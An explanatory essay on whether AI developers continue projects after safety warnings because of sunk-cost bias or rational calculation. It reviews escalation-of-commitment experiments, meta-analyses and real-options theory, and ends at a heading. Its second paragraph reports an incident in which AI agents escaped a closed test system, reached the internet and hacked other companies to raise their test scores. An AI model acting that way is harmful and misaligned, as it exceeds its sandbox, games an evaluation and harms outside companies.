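# Sunk-cost bias or rational continuation: why AI developers carry on after warnings

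## The decision to continue after a warning

Sunk-cost bias is the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already put into it, when its future costs and benefits alone would favour stopping. Behavioural scientists have studied this bias, and the wider habit of reinvesting in failing ventures, since the mid-1970s, with examples ranging from repairs on an old car to the Vietnam War. The bias may also explain why developers of artificial intelligence (AI) keep building a system after receiving evidence that it may be dangerous. A competing account is that continuing is in the developer's interest, given what rivals are doing, what it would lose by stopping and what it still stands to earn.

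In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken out of a closed test system, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode forced the company to pause its model training. That summer more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, which acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. When a company resumes work after such an episode, outsiders cannot tell from that decision whether its directors are influenced by what they have already spent, fear a competitor, or believe they have fixed the fault.

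The difficulty is older than AI. In April 1984 the director of construction for Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver, recommended cancelling it because of projected losses and a dispute with trade unions. The premier of British Columbia, William Bennett, overruled him. *Rational Escalation* (Chulkov, 2007) gives the final budget as $802 million, with an expected deficit of $311 million, and the cost of cancelling in 1984 as $80 million. Management scholars made the fair a standard case of leaders becoming too committed to turn back. *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, offers another reading, based on an interview with Bennett. He said the fair had several purposes, including tourism, trade with Pacific countries and new infrastructure, which suggests that its planners thought it worthwhile even at a loss. The critics had counted the operating deficit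 but not those benefits. Bennett's account is weak evidence of what drove the decision, since he was a politician explaining a contested choice afterwards. The deficit alone is also weak evidence, because a government may reasonably pay for a fair that never covers its costs.

### What the terms mean

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public projects, requires officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal. They should still consider the opportunity cost of resources they have already paid for, meaning what those resources would bring if sold or put to another use. An AI developer cannot recover the electricity and staff time that went into a finished training run, but it still has the chips and could rent them out or train something else on them. Only the part of the chips'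 price that it could not get back in this way is sunk.

A warning is new evidence that a project is more dangerous or less valuable than people thought. An avoidable cost is a future cost that stopping the project would save. If a company cannot cancel a contract for computing power, the payments it still owes are not avoidable.

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after bad news about it. Chulkov uses the term this way and argues that escalation can be the right decision. Much of the older literature defines escalation as a mistake. Radzicki and colleagues describe the "escalation phenomenon" as investment beyond the point where benefits equal costs. Under the neutral definition, every developer that invests further after a serious incident has escalated, whether or not it was wrong to do so.

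The term "sunk-cost effect" is similarly ambiguous. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes it as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it, and calls this behaviour irrational from the outset. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (Białek and Biesiada, 2025) defines it by behaviour and leaves the psychological cause open, but the definition applies only when people pass over a better alternative, so it also presupposes an error. It is clearer to separate the observed behaviour from the judgement that it is an error. The sunk-cost effect is the observed tendency to continue more often when more has been spent, whatever the cause. Sunk-cost bias is the part of that effect that no forward-looking reason explains.

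McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it is often rational to let past spending influence a decision, because the spending carries information, because a reputation is at stake, or because money and time are limited. Selection may also explain why those who spend more persist longer. Guenzel illustrates this with a shopping example in *In Too Deep* (2025), a study of corporate mergers. If shops sell the same good at different prices, people who buy at the high price have sunk more money, but on average they also wanted the good more, and would use it more for that reason alone. Similarly, a company that has put billions into a model probably expected more from it than a company that put in a few million. If the first company is slower to give up, the difference in spending need not be the cause.

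### The forward-looking rule

Someone who follows the forward-looking rule continues only if the expected remaining benefits, minus the remaining avoidable costs, exceed the value of the best alternative. With B for the benefits, C for the costs and A for the alternative:

continue only if B − C > A

Here A is what the people, equipment and money would earn elsewhere, minus the cost of moving them. The rule leaves out past spending, S, because it lowers the return from completing the project and from stopping it by the same amount. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) frames the decision as a comparison between the expected total benefits and costs of completing a project and those of stopping it. Both total costs include what the firm has already spent, so completing the project yields B − C − S and stopping it yields A − S.

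Suppose a firm has spent $80 million on a project and can't recover any of it. Finishing will cost another $20 million and should bring in $30 million, for a net gain of $10 million. The team and chips would be worth only $5 million on other work, so the firm continues. It ends up losing $70 million on the project, but it would have lost $75 million by stopping. A reader of the accounts might still call the decision folly, because the firm will have paid $100 million to earn $30 million. But the $80 million doesn't affect the choice, since finishing would be $5 million better than stopping however much the firm had already spent.

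Now suppose a warning cuts expected earnings to 22, perhaps because tests show the product is less reliable than customers require. Continuing nets 2 and the alternative is still worth 5, so a firm that follows the rule stops. If it continues anyway, sunk-cost bias is a possible explanation.

Guenzel's model of a manager who must keep or sell an acquired business shows what bias would add. An unbiased manager sells when the cash the business will bring is less than the price a buyer would pay. A biased one also suffers a private discomfort from selling, equal to the original purchase cost multiplied by a factor κ (the Greek letter kappa), and therefore holds on for longer. Carried over to the example, the biased manager continues whenever

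B − C > A − κS

With earnings of 22 and past spending of 80, the firm continues if κ exceeds 3/80, or 0.0375. A reluctance worth less than four cents for each dollar spent is therefore enough. If the firm had spent only 8, the reluctance would have to be ten times as strong. Past spending affects the decision under bias but not under the forward-looking rule.

Sunk-cost bias is still only one possible explanation, because an observer seldom knows the true values of B, C and A. The firm may have better information and expect B to be 28 where the observer expects 22. Part of the cost of 20 may be unavoidable. If the firm owes a cloud provider 4 whether or not it continues, the avoidable cost is 16, so continuing nets 6 and is again the right choice. The firm may also intend to continue only until the next round of tests and then decide, which the simple rule does not account for. Or its managers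 may be too optimistic about the market. That is an error, but it is not sunk-cost bias if they would be just as optimistic about a project on which they had spent nothing.

### When the danger falls on others

A warning can also leave the firm's prospects unchanged. Suppose expected earnings stay at 30, but an evaluation reveals a 10 percent chance that the finished system will cause a loss of 100 to people outside the firm, an expected loss of 10. If the firm will not have to pay for that loss, continuing still nets it 10, so it continues. For society as a whole, continuing nets 30 − 20 − 10 = 0, against 5 from the alternative, so stopping is better. The firm's best choice differs from society's whenever the probability of the loss is above 5 percent.

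| What the firm learns | Firm's net from continuing | Everyone's net from continuing | Value of the alternative | Verdict if the firm continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 | 10 | 5 | Privately rational |
| Earnings will be 22 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Possibly biased |
| 10 percent chance of a loss of 100 to outsiders | 10 | 0 | 5 | Privately rational but socially harmful |

The figures for everyone assume that the firm's earnings measure the project's value to the world, but they may not. Customers may gain more than they pay, and some of the 30 may be business that would otherwise have gone to a competitor, which makes the firm richer without adding much for anyone else.

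A common assumption about AI is that outsiders would bear most of the loss. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues that firms capture the private gains of building the most advanced systems but do not factor the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions about releasing and scaling them.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others. Evidence that a model is dangerous can also be evidence that it is powerful, so a warning of this kind might even raise the earnings a firm expects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. These arguments about incentives do not establish how large the uncounted loss is for any particular system.

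Some dangers would also harm the developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the catastrophe strikes every player alike, whereas in the usual case a third party suffers all the harm. A firm that shares in the disaster has a selfish reason for caution, though perhaps not a strong enough one to make it stop. In the example, the firm would stop only if its own loss in the disaster exceeded 50 and stopping removed the danger. Stopping may not remove the danger when rivals are building similar systems.

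People's stated reasons for continuing do not settle whether the decision was biased or rational. In 1981 two United States senators defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, by arguing that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion the government had already spent. Arkes and Blumer present this as sunk-cost reasoning, but concede in a footnote that the senators may have had other motives. They reply that the senators evidently found the sunk-cost argument more compelling than the alternatives. But the senators may only have expected it to persuade others. A board could likewise cite the 80 it has already spent when continuing would net 10, and so make the right decision for a bad reason.

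### Rational for whom

The word "rational" needs an owner, because the manager, the company, the state and the public can each do the sums correctly and disagree.

The manager's interests affect the decision most directly and are the easiest to mistake for bias. When earnings fall to 22, the company loses 3 by continuing instead of moving its team and chips to other work. But the manager who championed the project may lose far more by cancelling it, if that means publicly admitting a mistake. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) explains escalation in a similar way, through managers' reputations and private information. Such a manager understands that the 80 is sunk, but continuing still harms the company.

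The figures relevant to the company are its own earnings and costs, and whatever part of any damage it will have to pay for.

A state counts more of the possible losses than that, but not necessarily all of them. Officials who follow the Green Book consider costs and benefits to other public bodies, households, businesses and charities as well as to their own organisation, but ordinarily only for UK residents. If 60 of the possible loss of 100 would fall on people abroad, the expected loss at home is 4 and continuing nets 6, so a government that counted only its own residents would let the project proceed. Governments may also value national advantage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think other countries are not doing the same.

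The public, in the widest sense, includes everyone who could bear the loss, wherever they live. Stopping is the better choice only from the public's position, because only that calculation includes the whole expected loss of 10.

The diagnosis matters because a remedy for poor judgement won't stop a firm that has judged its own interests correctly. An independent reviewer with no attachment to the 80 already spent might persuade a biased firm to stop when expected earnings fall to 22. If the same reviewer were asked only what is best for the firm that stands to earn 30 while endangering outsiders, they would advise it to continue, because continuing nets 10 and stopping nets 5. Making that firm pay the expected loss of 10 would make stopping the better choice, since continuing would then net nothing. But the same charge could fail to stop a biased firm. A manager with a κ of 0.1 feels abandoning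 the project as a further loss of 8, and would continue even after paying in full for the risk.

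## What sunk-cost bias is and how well experiments support it

A manager may refuse to abandon an $80 million project because they hate waste, dread turning a possible loss into a certain one, or want to defend the decision to start it. Psychologists have proposed each of these as a cause of sunk-cost bias. Which cause is at work matters after a warning, because a new chief executive has no earlier decision to defend but might dislike waste as much as their predecessor did.

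Experiments can isolate the bias better than business history can, because an experimenter can assign past spending at random. However, most of the spending in these experiments is small or imaginary.

### Waste, losses and self-justification

Arkes and Blumer argue that people carry on because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted money. They asked students to imagine buying a frozen dinner on sale for $3, then an identical one at the full price of $5 for a friend, who falls ill. Both dinners are cooked, but the student can eat only one and must throw the other away. Of 89 students, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 dinner. Since the meals are identical, the most likely reason for choosing the $5 one is that throwing it away feels more wasteful. But the other 66, about three-quarters, had no preference, as economic theory predicts.

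Dislike of waste can also stop people from spending. In another of their scenarios, the owner of a printing company has just paid $200,000 for either delivery trucks or a new press, and a bankrupt competitor then offers a better press for $10,000. Among students told they had bought the trucks, 77 percent took the offer, compared with 53 percent of those told they had bought a press, although both groups were offered the same percentage improvement. Some who refused explained that they already had a good, expensive press.

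An explanation based on losses draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people value risky outcomes. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they had at the start. Losing $10 hurts more than winning $10 pleases, which is known as loss aversion. Each further dollar gained or lost also matters less than the one before, so going from a loss of $80 to a loss of $90 hurts less than losing the first $10. Someone already $80 down would therefore feel a further loss only slightly but a recovery strongly, and is more willing to gamble.

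The economist Richard Thaler applied this to a football fan deciding whether to go out in a snowstorm. Suppose that losing x dollars causes pain of 2√x, and that the storm is as unpleasant as losing $9, a pain of 6. Let the pleasure of the game also be worth 6. A fan with a free ticket is then indifferent between going and staying at home. A fan who paid $16 for the ticket feels −8 by staying at home, because 2√16 = 8. Going to the game gives

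6 − 2√(16 + 9) = −4

so the fan who paid goes. The storm hurts this fan less because it comes on top of a loss they already feel. If every lost dollar hurt equally, the ticket price would cancel out and both fans would be indifferent.

The argument also requires the fan to add the trouble of going out in the storm to the ticket price. Thaler's explanation is that people keep mental accounts. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) describes a person opening an account when they pay for something and closing it when they receive the benefit. Quitting early closes the account at a loss, which is painful. It also makes the loss certain, and people find certain losses especially hard to accept.

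Mental accounts can also lead to the opposite behaviour. *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* (Ting, 2009) reviews experiments by Chip Heath in which participants could track their spending and potential gains. They appeared to treat the expected payoff as a budget and withdrew sooner when their costs were likely to exceed it. A manager who budgets this way would be more likely to cancel a project after heavy spending.

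The idea that people continue in order to justify an earlier choice comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. Someone who believes they have good judgment but whose project is failing can ease that discomfort by acting as though the original decision was sound, for example by investing more. If this is the main cause of sunk-cost bias, the people who made the original decision should be the most reluctant to stop, and bad news should make them more reluctant.

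### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

In their best-known test, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to pay either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They left out six people who had come as couples, since couples would decide together whether to attend. The researchers colour-coded the ticket stubs so they could count how many each group used.

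Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for the $2 discount group and 3.29 for the $7 discount group. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The first-half differences were statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted their direction and used a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach. Each group also had fewer than 20 people. The $7 discount had almost the same effect as the $2 discount, although it left buyers with much less money at stake. Perhaps any discount made the tickets seem less valuable. Going to a play one has already paid for also costs no more money, unlike continuing to fund a project.

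The aircraft scenario comes closer to a company's decision. Students imagined running an airline company whose competitor had begun selling a plane invisible to radar. In one version, the students' company had its own radar-invisible plane 90 percent complete, but the competitor's was faster and more economical. The students decided whether to spend the last of the project's $10 million budget. In another version, nobody had started work, and an employee suggested spending $1 million to develop a plane that would also be slower and less economical than the competitor's. Arkes and Blumer worried that students might expect a $1 million plane to be inferior to a $10 million one, so they also ran a version in which the new project would cost $10 million.

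| Version | Already spent | Still to spend | Students who would spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 90 percent complete | Most of $10 million | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85 percent) |
| New $1 million project | Nothing | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17 percent) |
| New $10 million project | Nothing | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17 percent) |

The gap is very large, but the versions differ in more than past spending. In the first, $1 million completes a $10 million plane. In the second, the same money buys a cheaper plane, and in the third, an equally expensive plane costs $10 million. No two versions have the same plane and the same remaining cost but different past spending.

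When Arkes and Blumer asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed financially, those given the nearly finished project estimated a 41 percent chance on average, compared with 34 percent for those given the new proposal. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this greater optimism leads people to continue or whether people adopt it to defend a decision they have already made. Either would be a problem for a company weighing a warning, because the forward-looking rule relies on an honest estimate of future benefits.

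Arkes and Blumer also tested whether the effect depends on personal involvement. When the story was about the student's own company, 85 percent would finish the plane, compared with 64 percent when it was about "Acme Airlines". In a second test, students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 (54 percent) chose the $100 trip. In a variant, students imagined that they had won a free trip and could choose either destination, again expecting to prefer the one worth $50. Of 86 students, 44 (51 percent) chose the $100 trip. The proportions were similar, unlike in the Acme test, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement. The variant also casts doubt on whether the original ski question measured sunk-cost bias, because students chose the $100 trip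 about as often when they had no sunk cost to influence them. Some may have assumed that the more expensive trip would be better, despite being told otherwise.

### Responsibility for a failing choice

Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976) is the classic test of self-justification. In it, 240 University of Illinois undergraduates acted as a financial officer of an imaginary company with consumer and industrial divisions. To vary responsibility for the first choice, Staw had half of them choose which division would receive $10 million and told the other half that another officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

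Staw found that people gave more to the earlier choice when they had made it themselves, and more when it had gone badly. When both were true, the increase was larger than the two separate effects added together. This is the strongest evidence for self-justification, since people have most to justify when their own decision has failed.

In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same materials. They analysed answers from 400 people recruited online in the United States. They also registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave, on average, to the division chosen earlier, in millions of dollars.

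| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 11.49 | 8.41 |
| Another officer | 9.02 | 6.99 |

Responsibility increased commitment by about 0.4 standard deviations, close to Staw's original result. Bad results reduced commitment, the opposite of what Staw had found. There was also no sign that failure strengthened the effect of responsibility. Responsible participants gave 1.42 million more than the others after bad results and 2.47 million more after good ones, but these gaps did not differ significantly (F(1, 396) = 1.20, p = 0.273).

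The surviving part of Staw's claim is that people put more money into a choice they made themselves. Dhanda and colleagues count this as support for self-justification, but people may also have had a reason to prefer the division they picked. In the other condition, the experimenters made the first choice, so some participants must have inherited a division they would not have chosen. Ting cites later research in which people who had selected a division gave it more because they valued it more highly. Even participants who had made the first choice themselves gave their division less than half of the new money after it did badly, so on average they were moving funds away from it.

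The experiment also provides little evidence about sunk cost itself, because the earlier investment was $10 million for every participant. It tests whether a person's role in a decision affects their willingness to reverse it. The replication suggests that a chief executive who approved a project may favour it more than a successor would, but that a warning should weaken the chief executive's commitment.

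Evidence from other experiments is even less favourable. Dhanda and colleagues mention an earlier failed attempt to replicate Staw's study with Polish-speaking participants. They also tested the effect of responsibility in a scenario about a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive in time. Among 568 participants, those who had made the bet themselves were no more willing to continue it than those who had taken it over from someone else. Whether participants expected to find out what would have happened had they quit also made no difference, although it should have if people persist to avoid regret.

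### The average across studies

A meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues combined 100 effect sizes from more than 40 studies. On average, higher sunk costs moved people towards the option they had already invested in by 0.50 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that about 69 percent of people who had invested more would lean towards continuing more strongly than the average person who had invested less.

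They separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. The average was 0.58 for the first type and 0.44 for the second, though this difference could be due to chance. A company deciding whether to keep developing an AI model faces the second type.

The effect varies widely between studies. Among the project studies, the typical spread of the true effects was about 0.8 standard deviations, even after Roth and colleagues allowed for differences in design and participants. That is nearly twice the average effect, so many kinds of study probably produce no effect or a negative one.

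Much of the positive result comes from students. In project decisions, the 46 student samples had an average effect of 0.55, while the 12 non-student samples averaged −0.21, with a margin of error that included zero. The gap was no longer statistically significant once Roth and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies, so it may reflect how researchers ran the experiments as much as who took part. Only three samples consisted of non-students familiar with economic decisions, the people most like a company's directors.

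The effect also seemed to depend on time. It weakened over time when people had already paid for something and could choose whether to use it, as with the theatregoers in the second half of the season, but in project decisions it was larger when more time had passed since the first investment. If that second finding holds outside the laboratory, a developer would find it harder to give up research it had pursued for years than research it had begun last month. Roth and colleagues caution that they cannot separate elapsed time from the extra money and effort that usually go into a project as it continues.

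Roth and colleagues estimate that it would take 148 unreported studies with no effect to bring the average effect size down to 0.2, so unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the whole result. But flaws in the combined studies also affect a meta-analysis. Roth and colleagues included only experiments that deliberately varied past spending, and they acknowledge that in project decisions the measured effect may still partly reflect other causes of persistence.

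### When participants have something to lose

Of the 62 samples on project decisions in the meta-analysis, 58 came from hypothetical scenarios. Participants in such studies have nothing to gain or lose from their answers.

Daniel Friedman and colleagues designed a computer game in 2007 in which poor decisions cost players part of a limited budget. As Roth and colleagues describe it, players sailed between islands and dug for treasure, deciding when to leave each island for another. The cost of the voyage was sunk once a player had arrived, so it should not have affected how long they kept digging, and most players ignored it. This result counts against the view that sunk-cost bias is a general habit, since the game gave players repeated chances to show it.

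A field experiment in Zambia also found no consistent effect. Nava Ashraf and colleagues sold a water-purification solution to households at different prices and found that those who paid more did not use more of it. Roth and colleagues reply that people may have thought less about the price than they would in a written scenario, and that a household can store the product for later without feeling it has wasted anything. Both points are reasonable, but they also limit where we should expect the bias to appear.

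*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) presents the clearest challenge. Participants made an initial investment in a project, then decided whether to put in more money. The more they had invested at first, the less likely they were to continue, which is the reverse of the usual effect. Yet they showed the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios, and the reversal held even among those who showed it strongly. Answers to hypothetical scenarios therefore appear to be a poor guide to what people do with money at stake.

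A working-paper version, *Sunk cost in an investment decisions*, adds results on the proposed causes. Being responsible for the first investment made no difference to the second. People with a stronger aversion to waste did not react more strongly to sunk cost, which counts against the explanation Arkes and Blumer favour. Negrini and colleagues argue that the reversal could be explained by loss aversion, or by risk aversion in people who consider each choice in isolation. Researchers have also used the theory of losses to explain why people persist, so loss aversion alone does not predict whether past spending will make people more or less likely to continue.

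### Money spent or nearness to the end

As a project advances, the money spent on it grows and the work left usually shrinks. If people become more willing to continue as spending rises, either change could be the reason. Roth and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Howard Garland in which willingness to add money rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. But participants could also tell from that share how close the project was to completion. If the last 10 percent of the cost will deliver the whole benefit, continuing may be a sensible response to the low remaining cost rather than a bias.

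To separate the effects of spending and progress, an experiment must vary them independently. Donald Conlon and Garland did this in 1993 with a research and development project. According to later accounts, people's willingness to continue depended on how complete the project was, while the amount spent appeared to matter little. Garland and Conlon extended the work in *Too Close to Quit* (1998) to experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students. Completion again had a strong influence, and the typical sunk-cost effect did not appear.

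Ting summarises a 2000 experiment by Boehne and Paese that followed the same logic. The researchers told participants that a project was either 10 or 90 percent complete and, separately, that its sunk cost was low or high. Whatever the project had already cost, participants would invest more when it was 90 percent complete but not when it was 10 percent complete.

*Looking forward and looking back* (Moon, 2001) proposes that past spending and the need to finish each put pressure on a decision-maker, separately and together. The answers of 340 participants supported an account that includes both. Past spending may therefore still have some influence when people know how close a project is to completion, but the aircraft scenario cannot show how much, because the company in it had both spent most of the money and nearly finished the plane.

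Being swayed by how close a project is to completion could itself be an error. Researchers who stress this influence often argue that finishing replaces profit as the goal when the end comes into view. Ting tested this with a game in which participants tried to draw the one winning ball from a cage. Some began with ten balls and paid for every draw. Others began with fifteen and drew the first five for free. If they had not won by then, they faced ten balls with the same odds and prices as the first group. The experimenter did not put balls back, so the chance of winning rose with each draw, but so did the price. After the seventh paid draw, another cost more than it was worth on average.

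Participants who had begun with free draws paid for an average of 5.32 draws in the rounds they did not win, compared with 4.75 for the others. They were also more likely to keep drawing after it had stopped making sense. They had paid nothing for their earlier progress, so sunk cost can't explain the difference. However, Ting acknowledges that free draws produced more wins, and players with more points may have cared less about losing them. The points also had no cash value.

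Ting also varied the price of the draws. The group with higher prices bought fewer draws, 4.80 against 5.30, and Ting reports this as evidence that higher sunk costs reduce persistence. But higher prices raised the cost of the next draw as well as the total already spent. With ten balls left and a prize of 500 points, a draw was worth 50 points on average, and it might cost 38 points in the high-price condition and 15 in the other. A forward-looking player would also buy fewer draws at the higher price.

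In a second experiment, participants solved word puzzles to win a mug. Those who were closer to the target after the first round spent longer on the next puzzle, after an adjustment for how many words they had found. They also drew the mug larger when asked to sketch its size, which Ting treats as a sign that they valued it more. But the closest group needed about 10 more words on average and the furthest about 20, so the people who tried hardest also had less left to do. The cage experiment is better evidence that progress can lead people astray, because its two groups faced the same remaining costs.

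A desire to finish for its own sake would be a bias, but not sunk-cost bias. If a project had gone far over budget and still had a long way to go, sunk-cost bias would make people cling to it, while the desire to finish would be weak. People would continue a cheap project that was nearly done mainly because they wanted to finish it. A developer that receives alarming test results near the end of a training run has spent a great deal and has little left to do, so its decision to complete the run is consistent with either bias, or with a correct calculation of the remaining costs.

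### From students to directors

Laboratory experiments show that past spending sometimes affects decisions even when nobody's job or reputation is at stake. This makes sunk-cost bias a plausible influence on a company's directors, but the experiments do not measure how strongly it would affect them.

Studying economics does not reliably protect people from sunk-cost bias. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that term. About a third chose the more expensive trip, roughly the same share as among psychology students who had not studied economics. Roth and colleagues describe a study in which bank employees trained in economic decisions still favoured a holiday because they had paid for it. However, business students and certified accountants did better than psychology students in a decision about a property project, and another study found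 no sunk-cost effect among people familiar with the type of project decision involved. Directors may therefore handle a familiar investment well and still go wrong on an unfamiliar one, and an AI developer's directors may have little experience of deciding whether a promising system is too dangerous to finish.

Directors can also decide more than once, whereas most experimental scenarios describe a project in a few sentences, often without saying what it will earn, and ask for a single answer. Ting points out that people tend to escalate in experiments of this sort, but tend to withdraw as costs mount when they invest repeatedly and see the results. Missing information could explain part of the difference. In one of Heath's experiments, high sunk costs encouraged people to continue only when the scenario left out the expected payoff, apparently because they assumed that a larger investment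 would bring a larger return. Directors who receive regular forecasts have less need to rely on that assumption.

Other differences could make real executives more persistent than students. A student who cancels an imaginary aircraft project does not have to face its engineers or investors, and will not lose a bonus or a job. Experimenters leave out these pressures so that they can more easily attribute any remaining effect of past spending to bias.

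## Remaining costs, switching costs and the option to wait

Spending on a project usually lowers the cost of finishing it, so a company can be right to continue after a warning that would have been a good reason to stop a year earlier. Suppose a model costs $100 million to build and is expected to earn $120 million, while the team and chips would be worth $5 million on other work. A warning then cuts the expected earnings to $50 million. If the company has spent only $20 million, it should stop, because finishing would cost another $80 million. It should finish if it has already spent $80 million, since the remaining $20 million would bring in $50 million, and that gain of $30 million exceeds the $5 million from other work. The break-even point comes after $55 million of spending, when finishing would cost $45 million and gain the same $5 million as the other work.

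Of the two firms, only the bigger spender carries on, which is a sunk-cost effect even though neither firm has a sunk-cost bias.

The argument fails if the money has not bought progress. If the firm has spent 80 but its engineers now expect to need another 60, finishing would lose 10. A warning can raise the remaining cost, for example by revealing a fault that the engineers must repair before release. When a manager says a project has come too far to stop, that is a good reason to go on if it means that little work remains, but not if it means that a lot of money has been spent.

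Past spending can also reduce the alternatives when money is limited, a constraint that McAfee and colleagues mention. Suppose the firm began with 110 and can't borrow more. After spending 80, it has 30 left, enough to finish the model but not to start a better one that costs 40. If it had spent only 20, it could have switched.

### Payments owed either way

If a firm must make a future payment whether or not a project goes ahead, that payment is as unrecoverable as money already spent, so the forward-looking rule excludes both.

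Many contracts offer a partial way out. Suppose a developer owes $12 million for a year's computing power. Leaving that bill aside, finishing its project would earn $6 million more than it costs. If the developer can neither cancel the contract nor use the capacity for anything else, using it for the project costs nothing extra, and continuing gains $6 million. If the provider would accept $9 million to end the contract, stopping saves $3 million, so continuing gains only $3 million. If another company would rent the capacity for $7 million, the developer gives up that rent by using it, and continuing leaves it $1 million worse off than stopping. The original bill is $12 million in every case, but the computing cost that should influence the decision is zero, $3 million or $7 million.

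Stopping can save society a different amount than it saves the developer. A developer's payment to a provider only moves money between companies. By stopping, society saves the electricity the chips would have consumed and the use that other customers could make of them, possibly even when the developer saves nothing.

The developer could have avoided the whole 12 before it signed. A company that commits to years of computing power before testing a system therefore makes it more likely that continuing will be in its interest later, even if the tests go badly.

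### The price of starting again

Switching to other work is expensive when equipment or skills are useful only for the current work. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel and so loses its resale value when demand for steel falls. Many industries can use computers, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. Pindyck adds that spending on new workers is partly irreversible, because hiring, training and firing are expensive.

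Suppose a developer pauses a project for three months. Keeping the team idle costs 2 a month, or 6 in all. Disbanding it saves that money, but rebuilding the team later would cost 15, and there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will need it. The expected cost of disbanding is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so keeping the team is cheaper by 1.5. Disbanding would be cheaper if the chance of needing the team were below 40 percent, or if the pause lasted longer than 3.75 months.

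The calculation leaves out what the firm originally paid to recruit the team, which is useful only as a guide to what recruiting them again would cost. The case for keeping the idle team therefore doesn't depend on sunk costs, though to a critic it may look like wasting money on a project that the firm cannot bring itself to end. The firm could also reduce the loss below 2 a month by giving the team useful work during the pause, perhaps on the safety tests.

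The calculation can go wrong if the firm keeps extending the pause. Suppose the managers expect every month that work will resume the next month. They compare the cost of keeping the team for one more month, 2, with the expected cost of disbanding it, 7.5, and keep the team. After six months they have paid 12 to avoid an expected cost of 7.5. They were right to ignore what they had already paid, but wrong to keep trusting a forecast that had failed five times by the sixth month.

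### Waiting before an irreversible step

Switching costs matter more when the future is uncertain, because a firm may later need something it gave up. Economists analyse such choices with the theory of real options, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in their 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a step such as expanding, waiting or abandoning after learning more. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price for a certain time. The holder can buy if the share rises above that price, and otherwise loses only what they paid for the option.

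Pindyck illustrates the idea with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. At an average price of $100, the factory's output is worth $1,100 in today's money, so building now gains

1,100 − 800 = 300

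The usual textbook rule is to invest whenever this figure is positive. But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, a gain of 850 over its cost. This happens half the time and a year from now, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 850 / 1.1 = 386

The firm gives up a year's sales by waiting, yet comes out 86 ahead, because it never pays $800 for a factory worth $550.

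Waiting has this value only if the investment is irreversible and the firm can delay. If the firm could sell the factory back for $800, it would lose nothing by building at once. If it had to build today or never, it should build today, since $300 is better than nothing. Pindyck notes that a patent about to expire, or a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm, can remove the chance to wait. Even if the firm can wait, it should build at once if the factory costs less than about $642, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

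Real-options reasoning favours caution before a developer has paid for a large training run, but it can favour continuing afterwards.

### Entering late and leaving late

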